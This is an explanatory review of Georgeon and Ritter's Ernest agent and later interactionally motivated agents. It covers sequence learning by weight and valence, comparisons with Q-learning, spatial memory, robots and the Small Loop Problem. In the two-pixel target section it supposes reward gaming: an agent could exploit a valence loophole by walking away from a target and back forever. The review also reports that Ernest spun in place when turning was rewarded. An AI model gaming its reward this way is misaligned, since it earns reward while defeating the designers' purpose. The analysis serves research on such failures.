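Ernest's long-term memory consists of composite interactions. Each is a pair (c, i), meaning that interaction i once followed interaction c, and has a weight w that counts how often this has happened. Because c and i may be composites themselves, a single pair can hold a long sequence. The program repeats four steps:

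1. Select something to attempt, given the current context.
2. Enact it.
3. Learn by creating pairs or strengthening existing ones.
4. Update the context, which is a short list of interactions that have just been completed.

### Selecting by weight and valence

The program looks up every stored pair whose first part is in the current context. Each of these pairs proposes its second part, with a strength equal to the pair's weight times the valence of that second part. The program then adds up the proposals for each attempt a:

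strength(a) = Σ w(c, i) · val(i)

The sum covers the matching pairs in which i is a possible result of attempting a. An attempt with no proposals gets 0.

Georgeon and Ritter work through the 56th cycle of one run. Ernest had just turned right, touched an empty square and moved forward. Its context contained "move forward" and the composite "touch an empty square, then move forward". Six stored pairs matched this context, each with a weight of 1.

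| Attempt | Proposals | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 1 × 5 and 1 × (−5) | 0 |
| Turn | 1 × (−1) and 1 × (−1) | −2 |
| Touch | None | 0 |

Ernest had moved freely once in this context and bumped once, so the two memories cancelled out and moving tied with touching. The program picked moving at random, and Ernest bumped into a wall. The weight of the pair that had predicted the bump rose to 2, so this pair would contribute −10 the next time it matched.

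Because an untried attempt scores 0, Ernest chooses it over any attempt with a negative sum, so it does some exploring. But once an attempt has a positive sum in some context, Ernest will not choose an untried one there, even if the untried one would have been better.

The remaining pairs in this example proposed a composite interaction. A composite competes as a whole only if its weight is above 4. If its weight is 4 or less, the proposal goes to its first part when its valence is positive. Otherwise the program ignores the proposal, as it did here.

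This rule explains how Ernest learns to do something unpleasant for the sake of what follows. Suppose it has once touched a wall, turned and moved forward. The next time it touches a wall, its memory of turning proposes turning with a strength of −1. The composite "turn, then move forward" has a valence of −1 + 5 = 4, and since its weight is only 1, it passes that 4 to turning. The total is −1 + 4 = 3, so Ernest turns.

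The strength is a sum, not an average, so it depends on both how good an interaction is and how often it has happened. Ten memories of an interaction worth 1 outweigh one memory of an interaction worth 5. Familiar behaviour therefore tends to become more entrenched, whether or not it is the best available.

### Why Ernest touches before it moves

When the program selects a composite interaction, it carries out the parts in order without checking their valences again. After each part, it compares the feedback with what the sequence predicts and stops at the first difference, whether that is an unexpected failure or an unexpected success.

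On the 72nd cycle, Ernest selected "touch an empty square, then move forward" as a whole for the first time. It touched a wall instead, so the sequence stopped before the move. The attempt had a valence of −1, whereas a bump would have had a valence of −5. Ernest recorded −1 as the valence of this composite when it fails.

The advantage is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that the square ahead is empty. The average valence of each choice is

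moving at once: 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

touching first: (0 + 5)p − 1(1 − p) = 6p − 1

Touching first raises the average total valence by 4(1 − p), where p is the chance that the square is empty, so it is better whenever there is any risk of a wall. At even odds, the average is 2 when the agent touches first and 0 when it moves at once. Touching takes an extra step, but feeling an empty square has a valence of 0, so the step doesn't lower the total.

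Georgeon and Ritter changed the values in a second experiment. Moving was worth 10, bumping −10, touching a wall 0 and touching an empty square −1. If the square ahead is empty with probability p, touching first and moving only if it is empty yields 9p on average, while moving at once yields 20p − 10. Touching first is therefore better only if p is below 10/11, or about 91 percent. The designer's choice of values determines how likely an empty square must be before the agent does better by moving without checking.

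The program does not label touching as perception or moving as action. The two differ only in their valences and in what tends to follow them. Ernest still learns to use touching, which carries a small penalty, to find out whether it can move without incurring a larger one, a result that Georgeon and Ritter call original. They also argue that this is more than learning a rule such as "if there is a wall, don't move", because Ernest actively obtains the information it needs.

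A longer sequence can fail at several points, each with a different valence. After each failure beyond the first, the program replaces the sequence's stored failure valence with the average of that value and the latest one. If a sequence first fails with a valence of −1 and later with a valence of −5, the stored value goes from −1 to −3. The latest failure counts for half, so the stored value follows recent experience much more closely than the weights do.

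### Building longer sequences

Ernest learns in two ways after each cycle. First, the program pairs every interaction in the context with the interaction Ernest just enacted. If the pair is new, it enters memory with a weight of 1. Otherwise, its weight rises by 1. This extends known sequences forwards in time.

Second, the program combines the last two interactions that Ernest enacted into one composite and pairs it with the context that preceded them. This extends sequences backwards. In the wall example, it links touching a wall to "turn, then move forward". Without this link, Ernest would have had no reason to turn.

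The valence of a successful composite is the sum of its parts:

val(c, i) = val(c) + val(i)

On the 84th cycle, Ernest selected and completed a sequence of four steps: touch a wall, turn right, touch an empty square and move forward. The sequence's valence was −1 − 1 + 0 + 5 = 3. The context already contained a six-step sequence with a valence of 8, so the program combined the two and stored a new ten-step sequence with a valence of 11.

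Adding valences in this way favours longer sequences. With equal weights, the ten-step sequence is proposed more strongly than "touch an empty square, then move forward", even though it earns 1.1 per step and the shorter one earns 2.5. An agent that falls into a routine also keeps combining repetitions of it into longer composites. Georgeon and Ritter list getting trapped in such routines among the algorithm's main limitations and suggest adding boredom to interrupt them.

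A composite is always a single sequence without branches. If Ernest needs to do one thing when it feels a wall and another when it feels an empty square, it has to choose between competing proposals in the next selection.

### Why the context has to stay short

The number of pairs that Ernest creates or strengthens depends on how much the context contains. If Sₙ is the number of interactions in the context after cycle n, the two kinds of learning together affect

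Lₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + Sₙ₋₂

pairs when everything goes as expected. After a failure, the first term doubles, because the program records both what Ernest attempted and what actually happened.

Now suppose that the context included every sequence completed in the latest cycle. Each pair that Ernest had just learned would enter the next context, so S would equal L, and ignoring failures,

Lₙ = Lₙ₋₁ + Lₙ₋₂

This is the rule for the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The 20th number is 6,765 and the 50th is more than 12 billion. Ernest would soon be storing sequences that covered its whole history.

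The program therefore puts only a few interactions in the context: the one Ernest just enacted, the second half of that interaction if it is a composite, and other completed sequences that have passed the threshold of 4. After a failure, the program also includes the failed attempt. With these limits, Ernest learned between 0 and 10 new pairs per cycle, so its memory grew roughly in proportion to time. After the 84th cycle, the context contained only four interactions, but they covered the last six steps.

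The same threshold controls both when Ernest may perform a sequence as a whole and when that sequence can help form longer ones. Ernest would adopt long sequences sooner with a lower threshold than with a higher one, but might settle for less satisfying sequences. The designer has to choose the threshold as well as the valences.

Because sequences vary in length, Ernest doesn't need to know in advance how far back to look. Feeling an empty square after a right turn can lead to a different choice than feeling one after a move. This partly makes up for the missing labels, since what Ernest did on the way to a square helps distinguish it from others that feel the same.

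### Counting experience or propagating value

Georgeon and Ritter contrast their algorithm with classical reinforcement learning, of which Q-learning is a standard example. Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The reward for a later step gradually raises the estimates for the steps that lead to it.

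Consider again an agent that faces a wall, turns (−1) and moves forward (5), and suppose that it can recognise both situations. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, with all estimates starting at 0. After the first attempt, the estimate for turning is −0.5 and the estimate for moving is 2.5. If the agent repeats the two steps, the estimate for turning becomes

−0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.5) = 0.375

The value of moving has now spread back to turning. Ernest gets a similar result by storing the sequence "turn, then move forward" with its total valence of 4. Its weights record only how often one thing has followed another, so valences never change them. Ernest uses the valences when it makes its next choice.

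Because the counts are stored separately from the valences, changing a primitive valence wouldn't make them wrong. A designer who changed the value of moving could recalculate the composites from their parts, whereas a Q-learning agent would have to relearn its estimates. The disadvantage is that old experience never fades. If Ernest has moved freely 20 times in some context, it takes 20 bumps there to bring that sum to 0, unless other memories affect it. If a Q-learning agent ignored the future and valued moving at 5, one bump would bring its estimate to 0 at α = 0.5.

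Q-learning is also guaranteed to find the best policy if it can recognise every state, keeps trying every action and reduces α in a suitable way. Ernest has no such guarantee, and Georgeon and Ritter acknowledge that it cannot determine whether the routine it has settled into is the best. But their grid does not meet the first condition, because the agent can't tell the squares apart. A comparison with a reinforcement learning agent that has a memory would be fairer, but they did not test one.

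### Pairs instead of triples

The name "schema mechanism" comes from Gary Drescher, who wanted to model how intelligence develops in infants. *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.* (Drescher, 1980) proposed a mechanism, based on Piaget's account of the sensorimotor period, in which schemas compete and evolve. "Genetic" refers to the genesis of intelligence, not to genes. Drescher-style programs store the triples of perception, action and perception mentioned earlier.

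Suppose an agent touches a wall, turns right and touches an empty square. A triple might store this as "wall ahead, turn right, empty square ahead". Ernest stores "touch a wall" followed by the composite "turn right, then touch an empty square". The empty square appears here only as the result of touching, so the sequence also records how to check for one.

Georgeon and Ritter report that programs based on triples run into a combinatorial explosion as the environment becomes more complex. For example, an agent with ten yes-or-no sensors and four actions has 1,024 possible readings and 1,024 × 4 × 1,024, or about 4.2 million, possible triples. The programs they describe also explore at random, so nothing directs them to the schemas that matter.

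Using pairs does not by itself solve this problem. If each of Ernest's four attempts could produce any of those 1,024 readings, Ernest would have 4,096 primitive interactions and about 16.8 million possible pairs, four times the number of triples. Its memory stays manageable partly because Ernest gets only one bit of feedback, and so has six primitive interactions and 36 possible pairs.

The valences help by making Ernest spend its time on sequences it expects to be satisfying. As Georgeon and Ritter put it, the agent learns "only what its motivations make it experience". It therefore knows little about the parts of its environment it doesn't visit in its favourite routine, while an agent that explored at random might eventually learn about them.

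### Adding a memory for space

Ernest learns about order in time but not about space. Gay and colleagues point out that agents of this kind could not detect that three left turns are equivalent to one right turn. These agents also stopped pursuing an object as soon as it left their sensors' range, even if it was just behind them.

To fix this, Georgeon and colleagues added a short-term memory of where interactions have taken place. IDEAL's *Formalism for a spatio-sequential policy coupling* gives the example of an agent that touches something on its right and then turns left. The object is now behind it, so the agent has to update its memory even though the object hasn't moved.

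The calculation is simple for quarter turns. Let (x, y) be the position of an interaction, with x measured ahead of the agent and y to its left. Then

turn left: (x, y) → (y, −x)

turn right: (x, y) → (−y, x)

move forward one square: (x, y) → (x − 1, y)

An object one square to the right is at (0, −1). After a left turn, it is at (−1, 0), directly behind. Applying the left-turn rule three times takes (x, y) to (−y, x), the same result as one right turn. Ernest could not discover this equivalence, but it now follows from how the memory works.

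*Autonomous object modeling based on affordances* pairs each interaction with a position and calls the result an act. An act has the same valence as its interaction, whatever the position. The agent also needs information about where each interaction happened and how far it has moved, which the paper compares to cues that animals get from their ears, eyes and sense of balance.

An agent that has the positions of its interactions can learn about objects from interactions that overlap in space. If it sees violet at one spot and later eats there, it can associate the two and represent violet things as edible. Georgeon, Marshall and Riccardo Manzotti built this into their Enactive Cognitive Architecture in 2013. According to Gay and colleagues, the program had to give the agent the coordinates of its interactions, and the architecture could not handle objects that the agent changed, such as prey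 that disappeared when eaten.

Gay and colleagues removed the first requirement by making the agent learn about space from its interactions. For each interaction i, it learns a "signature", a function Sᵢ(E) that takes everything the agent is currently experiencing, E, and returns a number from −1 (i will certainly fail) to 1 (i will certainly succeed). The signature for eating, for example, comes to depend on seeing prey in the right place. The agent identifies places by the sequences of interactions that lead to them. It is drawn to places where it expects to eat because eating has a high valence.

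This agent needed much richer feedback than Ernest. Besides seven primary interactions, such as moving and eating, it had 8,100 visual ones, each combining a movement, a colour and one of 450 positions in its field of view. It had no information about what these positions were, but the designers had arranged them in a regular grid.

### From grids to robots

A robot has to build its spatial memory from imprecise measurements. In *Simultaneous Localization and Active Phenomenon Inference (SLAPI)*, Georgeon, Vidal and colleagues (2022) used a small wheeled robot that located objects by their echoes. Its movements could be off by about 20 percent, and its echo sensor picked up anything within a 70-degree cone. The robot kept one map centred on itself and another that stayed fixed as it moved.

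The robot represents an object, or "phenomenon", as a set of interactions at particular positions, together with a confidence between 0 and 1. When it detects an echo near a known object, it measures the gap between the new position and the nearest stored one, and corrects its estimate of its own position by

correction = confidence × gap

With a gap of 10 centimetres, the correction is 2 centimetres at a confidence of 0.2 and 9 centimetres at 0.9. Confidence starts low, so the robot at first relies mostly on its own position estimate and uses the echoes to work out the object's shape. Its confidence rises each time it completes a circuit and recognises its starting point, and it increasingly uses the object to correct its position.

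The robot chooses its actions much as Ernest does, by matching recent experience to the beginnings of stored sequences and following the strongest proposal. But its designers wrote these sequences in advance to make it circle objects, so it learned the shapes of objects but not the circling that revealed them.

*Artificial Interactionism* describes a fuller architecture that combines Ernest's sequence learning with both kinds of map and a store of object types, which the agent defines by the interactions they allow. The agent can also simulate an interaction in its spatial memory before trying it. The paper acknowledges that the system's built-in assumptions include space and time, and compares this to Kant's view that the mind supplies them as the form of all perception.

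The earlier mathematical model, the Enactive Markov Decision Process of 2013, required only that the environment return the interaction the agent had enacted. *Artificial Enactive Inference in Three-Dimensional World* (Georgeon, Lurie and Robertson, 2024) replaced it with a Spatial Enactive Markov Decision Process, in which the agent runs control loops in a three-dimensional space that contains objects. A control loop is a short routine that acts and responds to feedback until it finishes, such as moving forward until something blocks the way. Two papers from 2025, *Schema Mechanisms 2.0* and *A Spatio-temporal Schema Mechanism*, continue this line of work.

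The 2024 spatial model is designed to keep learning manageable as environments become more complex, but it relies on stronger assumptions about the world than Ernest's algorithm does. Ernest's algorithm would work in any environment that returned success or failure, even one with no geometry. The spatial model relies on interactions happening at locations in space and on objects explaining them. These assumptions hold for nearly every physical robot.

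## What interactionally motivated agents have done in experiments

Georgeon's agents have no task, so researchers judge them mainly by whether they earn more valence over time and whether their behaviour looks sensible. The most complete figures come from Ernest's small loop.

### A hundred runs on the loop

The loop has eight squares around a single wall square. Georgeon and Ritter used the valences given earlier: 5 for moving, −5 for bumping, −1 for turning or touching a wall, and 0 for touching an empty square. They ran the program 100 times, clearing Ernest's memory before each run and stopping once it kept repeating one sequence. Reaching that point took 72 decision cycles on average. A cycle can contain several steps, because Ernest can carry out a whole sequence in one cycle.

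The best sequence is to move twice and turn once, which takes Ernest along one side of the loop and round the corner. Its total valence is 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 over three steps, or 3.00 per step.

| Runs | What Ernest settled on | Valence per step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Circling with the best sequence | 3.00 |
| 46 | Circling with one or two extra steps per side | 1.60 to 2.25 |
| 18 | Circling with three extra steps per side | 1.33 |
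| 14 | Staying on one part of the loop | 0.40 to 1.40 |

Ernest therefore circled the loop in 86 runs, and its average over all 100 was 1.92 per step. The extra steps were mostly touches. In the run that Georgeon and Ritter describe in detail, Ernest touched the square ahead before every move and earned 1.33 per step. Touching an empty square subtracts no valence, but it uses up a step, and an agent that knew the route gained nothing by checking it because the walls never moved.

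Georgeon and Ritter compare the average of 1.92 with −0.93 for Ernest without any learning and −0.38 when it could learn only the shortest composites. Longer sequences clearly helped, but the first of these baselines is very low. An agent that chooses among the four attempts at random has an open square ahead about 40 percent of the time on this loop, so its average is

[0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) + 0.6 × (−1) − 1 − 1] / 4 = −0.90

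Without learning, Ernest did about as well as chance. An agent that follows a simple hand-written rule is harder to beat. It touches the square ahead, moves if the square is empty, and turns right if it is a wall. Once it is going clockwise, it earns 8 every six steps, or 1.33 per step. With learning, Ernest did better than that in 69 of the 100 runs, though no one had told it what a wall was.

### A longer route

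In a second, more complicated maze, Ernest could also touch the squares to its left and right. Georgeon and Ritter used the second set of valences described earlier, in which turning is worth 0 if Ernest ends up facing an empty square and −5 if it ends up facing a wall.

In one reported run of 205 cycles, Ernest stopped bumping into walls after cycle 67. By cycle 131, it had a routine for corners. When it felt a wall ahead, it touched the square on its left. If that square was blocked, it touched the one on its right, and turned right if that one was open. It completed its first tour of the maze at cycle 171 and its second at cycle 205.

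The second tour took only 34 cycles, which suggests that Ernest had learned the route. Part of the reduction comes from how cycles are counted, since Ernest was carrying out longer sequences by then. Georgeon and Ritter give no averages over repeated runs in this maze.

Both environments were corridors, and Ernest did worse in open space. When Georgeon and Ritter replaced the central wall of the first loop with an empty square, Ernest became less likely to find the circuit. Moving twice and turning once still earned 3.00 per step, but there was no longer a wall to keep Ernest on the path while it learned.

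### Two pixels and a target

A later agent had a simple form of vision, modelled on the horseshoe crab, whose eyes respond to movement. Georgeon and Sakellariou gave it two "pixels", each covering 90 degrees, which could detect only blue targets. Moving forward had a valence of 0, and bumping −8. Each eye then added its own value:

| What happened to the target in that eye | Added valence |
|---|---|
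| It appeared | 15 |
| It came closer | 10 |
| The agent reached it | 15 |
| It disappeared | −15 |

The agent learned to reach targets in open space. In some runs it walked past the target until the target disappeared from view, then turned back and lined itself up. In others it approached in a zigzag. Once an agent had learned one of these strategies, it used the same one for new targets.

The published trace shows why the agent can gain by walking past the target. It took five steps with the target growing in its right eye (50), lost sight of it (−15) and turned until it appeared again (15). A second turn brought the target into one eye and out of the other (0). The agent then took a step towards the target (10), turned to face it (15), took another step with both eyes on it (20) and reached it (30). The 12 moves earned 125 in total.

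Georgeon and Sakellariou then let the agent turn and move in finer steps. With the same valences and learning program, it learned a similar strategy. This is some of the better evidence that the method isn't limited to one grid, although they report no success rate in either world.

However, every positive valence in this experiment refers to the target. An engineer who wanted a robot to reach blue objects might write much the same reward, including the small rewards for getting closer. The agent calculates these values from what its eyes detect, not from its true distance to the target, but they still encode success in one task.

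The values also contain a loophole, because the agent gains valence by approaching the target but loses none by moving away. If the target is straight ahead, the agent could turn its back on it (−30), walk five squares away (0), turn round (30) and walk back (5 × 20 = 100). It would gain 100 in 14 steps and could repeat this for ever. Reaching the target earns 30, but in the published trace the target then disappears from both eyes, so the agent loses 30. An agent that maximised its total valence would therefore have a reason never to reach the target, much like the boat that circled in its lagoon. Ernest's algorithm didn't find this loophole in the published run, perhaps because it builds on sequences it has already experienced and doesn't search for the highest possible total.

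Besides losing track of hidden targets, the agent could not switch between kinds of object, such as food when hungry and water when thirsty.

### The Small Loop Problem

In *The Small Loop Problem*, Georgeon (2012) invited other researchers to build an agent that would organise its behaviour "smartly" on a slightly harder loop. The loop has 12 squares and a notch in the upper-right corner, so an agent going clockwise has to turn right at five corners and left at one. The agent can move, turn either way, and touch the square ahead or on either side.

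*The Small Loop Challenge*, a page from LIRIS, the Lyon laboratory where Georgeon worked, provides the software and rules. The reference valences are 5 for moving, −10 for bumping, −3 for turning, −1 for touching an empty square and −2 for touching a wall. An entry must not rely on these numbers or on knowing what the interactions mean. If the labels "touch front wall" and "turn left" were swapped, the agent should still behave the same way. Anyone can check this rule by running the program, which makes it more useful than a general claim that an agent has no built-in knowledge.

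Georgeon's agent learned to touch ahead before moving and to touch the side before turning. Its behaviour became stable after about 300 steps from one starting position, but took about 600 from another because the agent had trouble with the notch. Georgeon wrote in March 2012 that the work had "only partially solved this problem", since the agent didn't learn the spatial layout it needed to handle the notch well.

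The agent also kept touching ahead on the long sides, where moving was safe. A perfect lap takes 12 moves and six turns, which earn 60 − 18 = 42 in 18 steps, or 2.33 per step. An agent that touches ahead before every move adds 12 touches of empty squares and six of walls, so it earns 18 in 36 steps, or 0.50 per step, even if it never touches to the side. Checking for walls is useful while the agent is learning, but an agent that always checks loses most of the valence available on this loop.

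In *A Challenge for Emergent Cognition*, Georgeon (2012) announced a conference paper with James Marshall on how a newer version, Ernest 11.2, handles the problem. *Demonstrating sensemaking emergence in artificial agents* later used the same loop to test whether an agent makes sense of its world. An agent passes if it exploits regularities as though it at least partly understood how the environment works. The paper concludes only that an earlier agent seems capable of "a rudimentary form of sensemaking".

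### Sharks and physical robots

The simulated sharks in *Artificial Interactionism* have richer senses than the two-pixel agent. Each shark sees through 12 pixels covering 180 degrees, feels solid blocks around it, and can push itself forward, left or right. It doesn't know at first what these pushes do. The sharks learn that they can eat violet patches, bump into solid blocks and socialise with other sharks. They then tend to approach the patches and one another and to avoid the blocks. They also have a spatial memory, so they can remember a violet patch that has left their field of view, which the two-pixel agent could not do.

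Guillermin and Georgeon describe the sharks' behaviour and provide an online demonstration, but they don't report how much the sharks eat, how long they take to learn or how often they fail. The sharks also receive a positive valence when an object grows larger in view, which gives them a reason to explore. Here too, the designers supplied the attraction to objects that the agents displayed.

In Georgeon and colleagues' 2022 experiment, a wheeled robot built different outlines for one moneybox and for two side by side. The robot wandered at random until it detected an object, then followed a programmed circling routine until the experimenter removed the object. Because the circling was programmed, the experiment supports the mapping method but not the idea that valences lead a robot to useful behaviour.

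The three-dimensional model of 2024 also came with an experiment, which Georgeon and colleagues present as a proof of concept that the neuroscientific theory of enactive inference can be applied to artificial intelligence and robotics.

### Judging an agent without a task

Georgeon and Sakellariou argue that ordinary performance scores don't suit an agent with no predefined goal. They instead propose seven criteria, which build on earlier work by Oudeyer and colleagues. They judge most of these by reading a record of the agent's actions. The last column below lists a possible stricter test for each criterion.

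| Criterion | What the agent should do | A stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Objective hedonism | Earn more valence as it learns | Measure the average valence per step |
| Hedonistic temperance | Accept something unpleasant that leads to something better | Compare it with an agent that considers only the next step |
| Situational categorisation | Adjust its behaviour to the kind of situation | Predict its choices in new examples of each kind |
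| Situational disambiguation | Distinguish situations that produce the same feedback | Erase its recent memory and see whether its choices get worse |
| Graceful readaptation | Adjust to changes without losing what it knows | Move a wall, then move it back, and time the recovery |
| Active perception | Act in order to learn about its situation | Make the feedback from touching random and see whether it stops touching |
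| Individuation | Develop different habits in different runs | Compare the habits across many runs |

Objective hedonism is the easiest to measure, but Georgeon and Sakellariou require only "good-enough" values and say that nobody can define these precisely. Without a threshold, almost any improvement would count as success. Hedonistic temperance is an easy criterion for a learning agent to meet, since standard Q-learning meets it too.

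Active perception is more interesting, because Ernest discovers on its own that touching is useful. *An Enactive Approach to Autonomous Agent and Robot Learning* reports that a related algorithm also developed active perception. But the agent on the Small Loop kept touching where it could have predicted the result, so it had learned a useful routine but not when it needed the information.

Individuation can also arise because agents get trapped in inferior routines. Ernest settled into many different routines in its 100 runs, and only 22 runs ended in the best one. Georgeon and Ritter list getting trapped this way as a limitation, while Georgeon and Sakellariou count different habits as a sign of development. Random choices or different starting positions can produce these differences. The Small Loop agent has no randomness, so it always behaves identically from the same start. Different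 habits would be stronger evidence of development if each suited the agent's circumstances equally well.

Georgeon and Sakellariou do not claim that either of the agents they analyse readapts gracefully. Georgeon and Ritter mention other experiments in which Ernest reused short sequences after its environment changed, but give no figures.

Human observers are another possible source of evidence. Georgeon and Ritter write that people watching Ernest can infer states such as enjoyment, pain and hope. Guillermin and Georgeon suggest adapting the Turing test by asking observers whether a robot seems curious or playful. Such impressions can be misleading. Many people thought the moneybox robot intended to study the object carefully because it kept its head pointed at the object, but its designers had programmed it to do that.

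### Valences picked for the behaviour

Georgeon and Ritter say openly that the modeller sets the valences "according to the behavior he or she intends to generate". The values changed from one experiment to the next:

| Interaction | First loop | Second maze | Two-pixel agent | Small Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Bump into a wall | −5 | −10 | −8 | −10 |
| Turn towards an empty square | −1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
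| Turn towards a wall | −1 | −5 | −5 | −3 |
| Touch an empty square | 0 | −1 | Not available | −1 |
| Touch a wall | −1 | 0 | Not available | −2 |

The two-pixel agent also had the values for targets given above. A designer who penalises bumping heavily, penalises touching only slightly and rewards movement has already described much of how a maze explorer should behave. The agent still has to discover, without a map, which sequences achieve this. But these experiments don't show that one set of inborn preferences produces sensible behaviour across very different worlds.

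When Georgeon and Ritter gave turning a positive valence, Ernest learned to spin in place forever. They remark that spinning earned it good satisfaction but wasn't very interesting. The agent may be a success by the criterion of objective hedonism, so the judgement that it failed has to come from the designer's idea of what an agent should do.

Spinning may not have been the best way to earn valence. If turning is worth t and the other values on the first loop stay the same, circling earns (10 + t)/3 per step, while spinning earns t. Circling is better whenever t is below 5. At t = 1, for example, it earns 3.67 per step and spinning earns 1. Ernest can still get stuck spinning, because turning always succeeds and its positive total keeps Ernest from trying anything unfamiliar. The spinning could therefore be caused by a poorly chosen value or by a learning algorithm that stops exploring too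 soon.

Adding boredom, as Georgeon and Ritter propose, might get Ernest out of such a routine. Boredom would be another source of motivation, closer to curiosity, and the designer would have to decide how strong to make it.

### Comparisons that are missing

Georgeon and Ritter compared Ernest only with reduced versions of itself. They explain that they found no similar experiments in the literature, and that the usual maze studies let the agent identify every state, reward it at a goal and often train it over thousands of runs. Ernest settled into a routine within a single short run without any of these advantages, which counts in its favour.

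Ernest could still have been compared fairly with a standard learner that has a short memory. On the first loop, the best policy is to turn after two moves in a row and otherwise move, so it depends only on the last two interactions. Six primitive interactions make 36 possible pairs, so a Q-learning agent choosing among four attempts would need a table of only 144 estimates. It could receive Ernest's valences as its rewards. This test would show whether Ernest's hierarchy of sequences learns faster, or finds better routes, than a conventional algorithm given the same information.

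Searches turn up no such test and no independent replication of the loop results, although one may exist. The closest to a comparison between research groups is *Single agents can be constructivist too*, in which Georgeon's group used one of its earlier agents to revisit and extend experiments by Roesch and colleagues. The paper argues that a single agent can have intentions of its own without the distributed processing that Roesch and colleagues had proposed. Because the work comes from Georgeon's group, it is not an independent check on Ernest.

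Hadfi put an enactive agent and a conventional one in the same maze but gave them different rewards, so a difference in how well they foraged could come from the rewards, the learning method or both.
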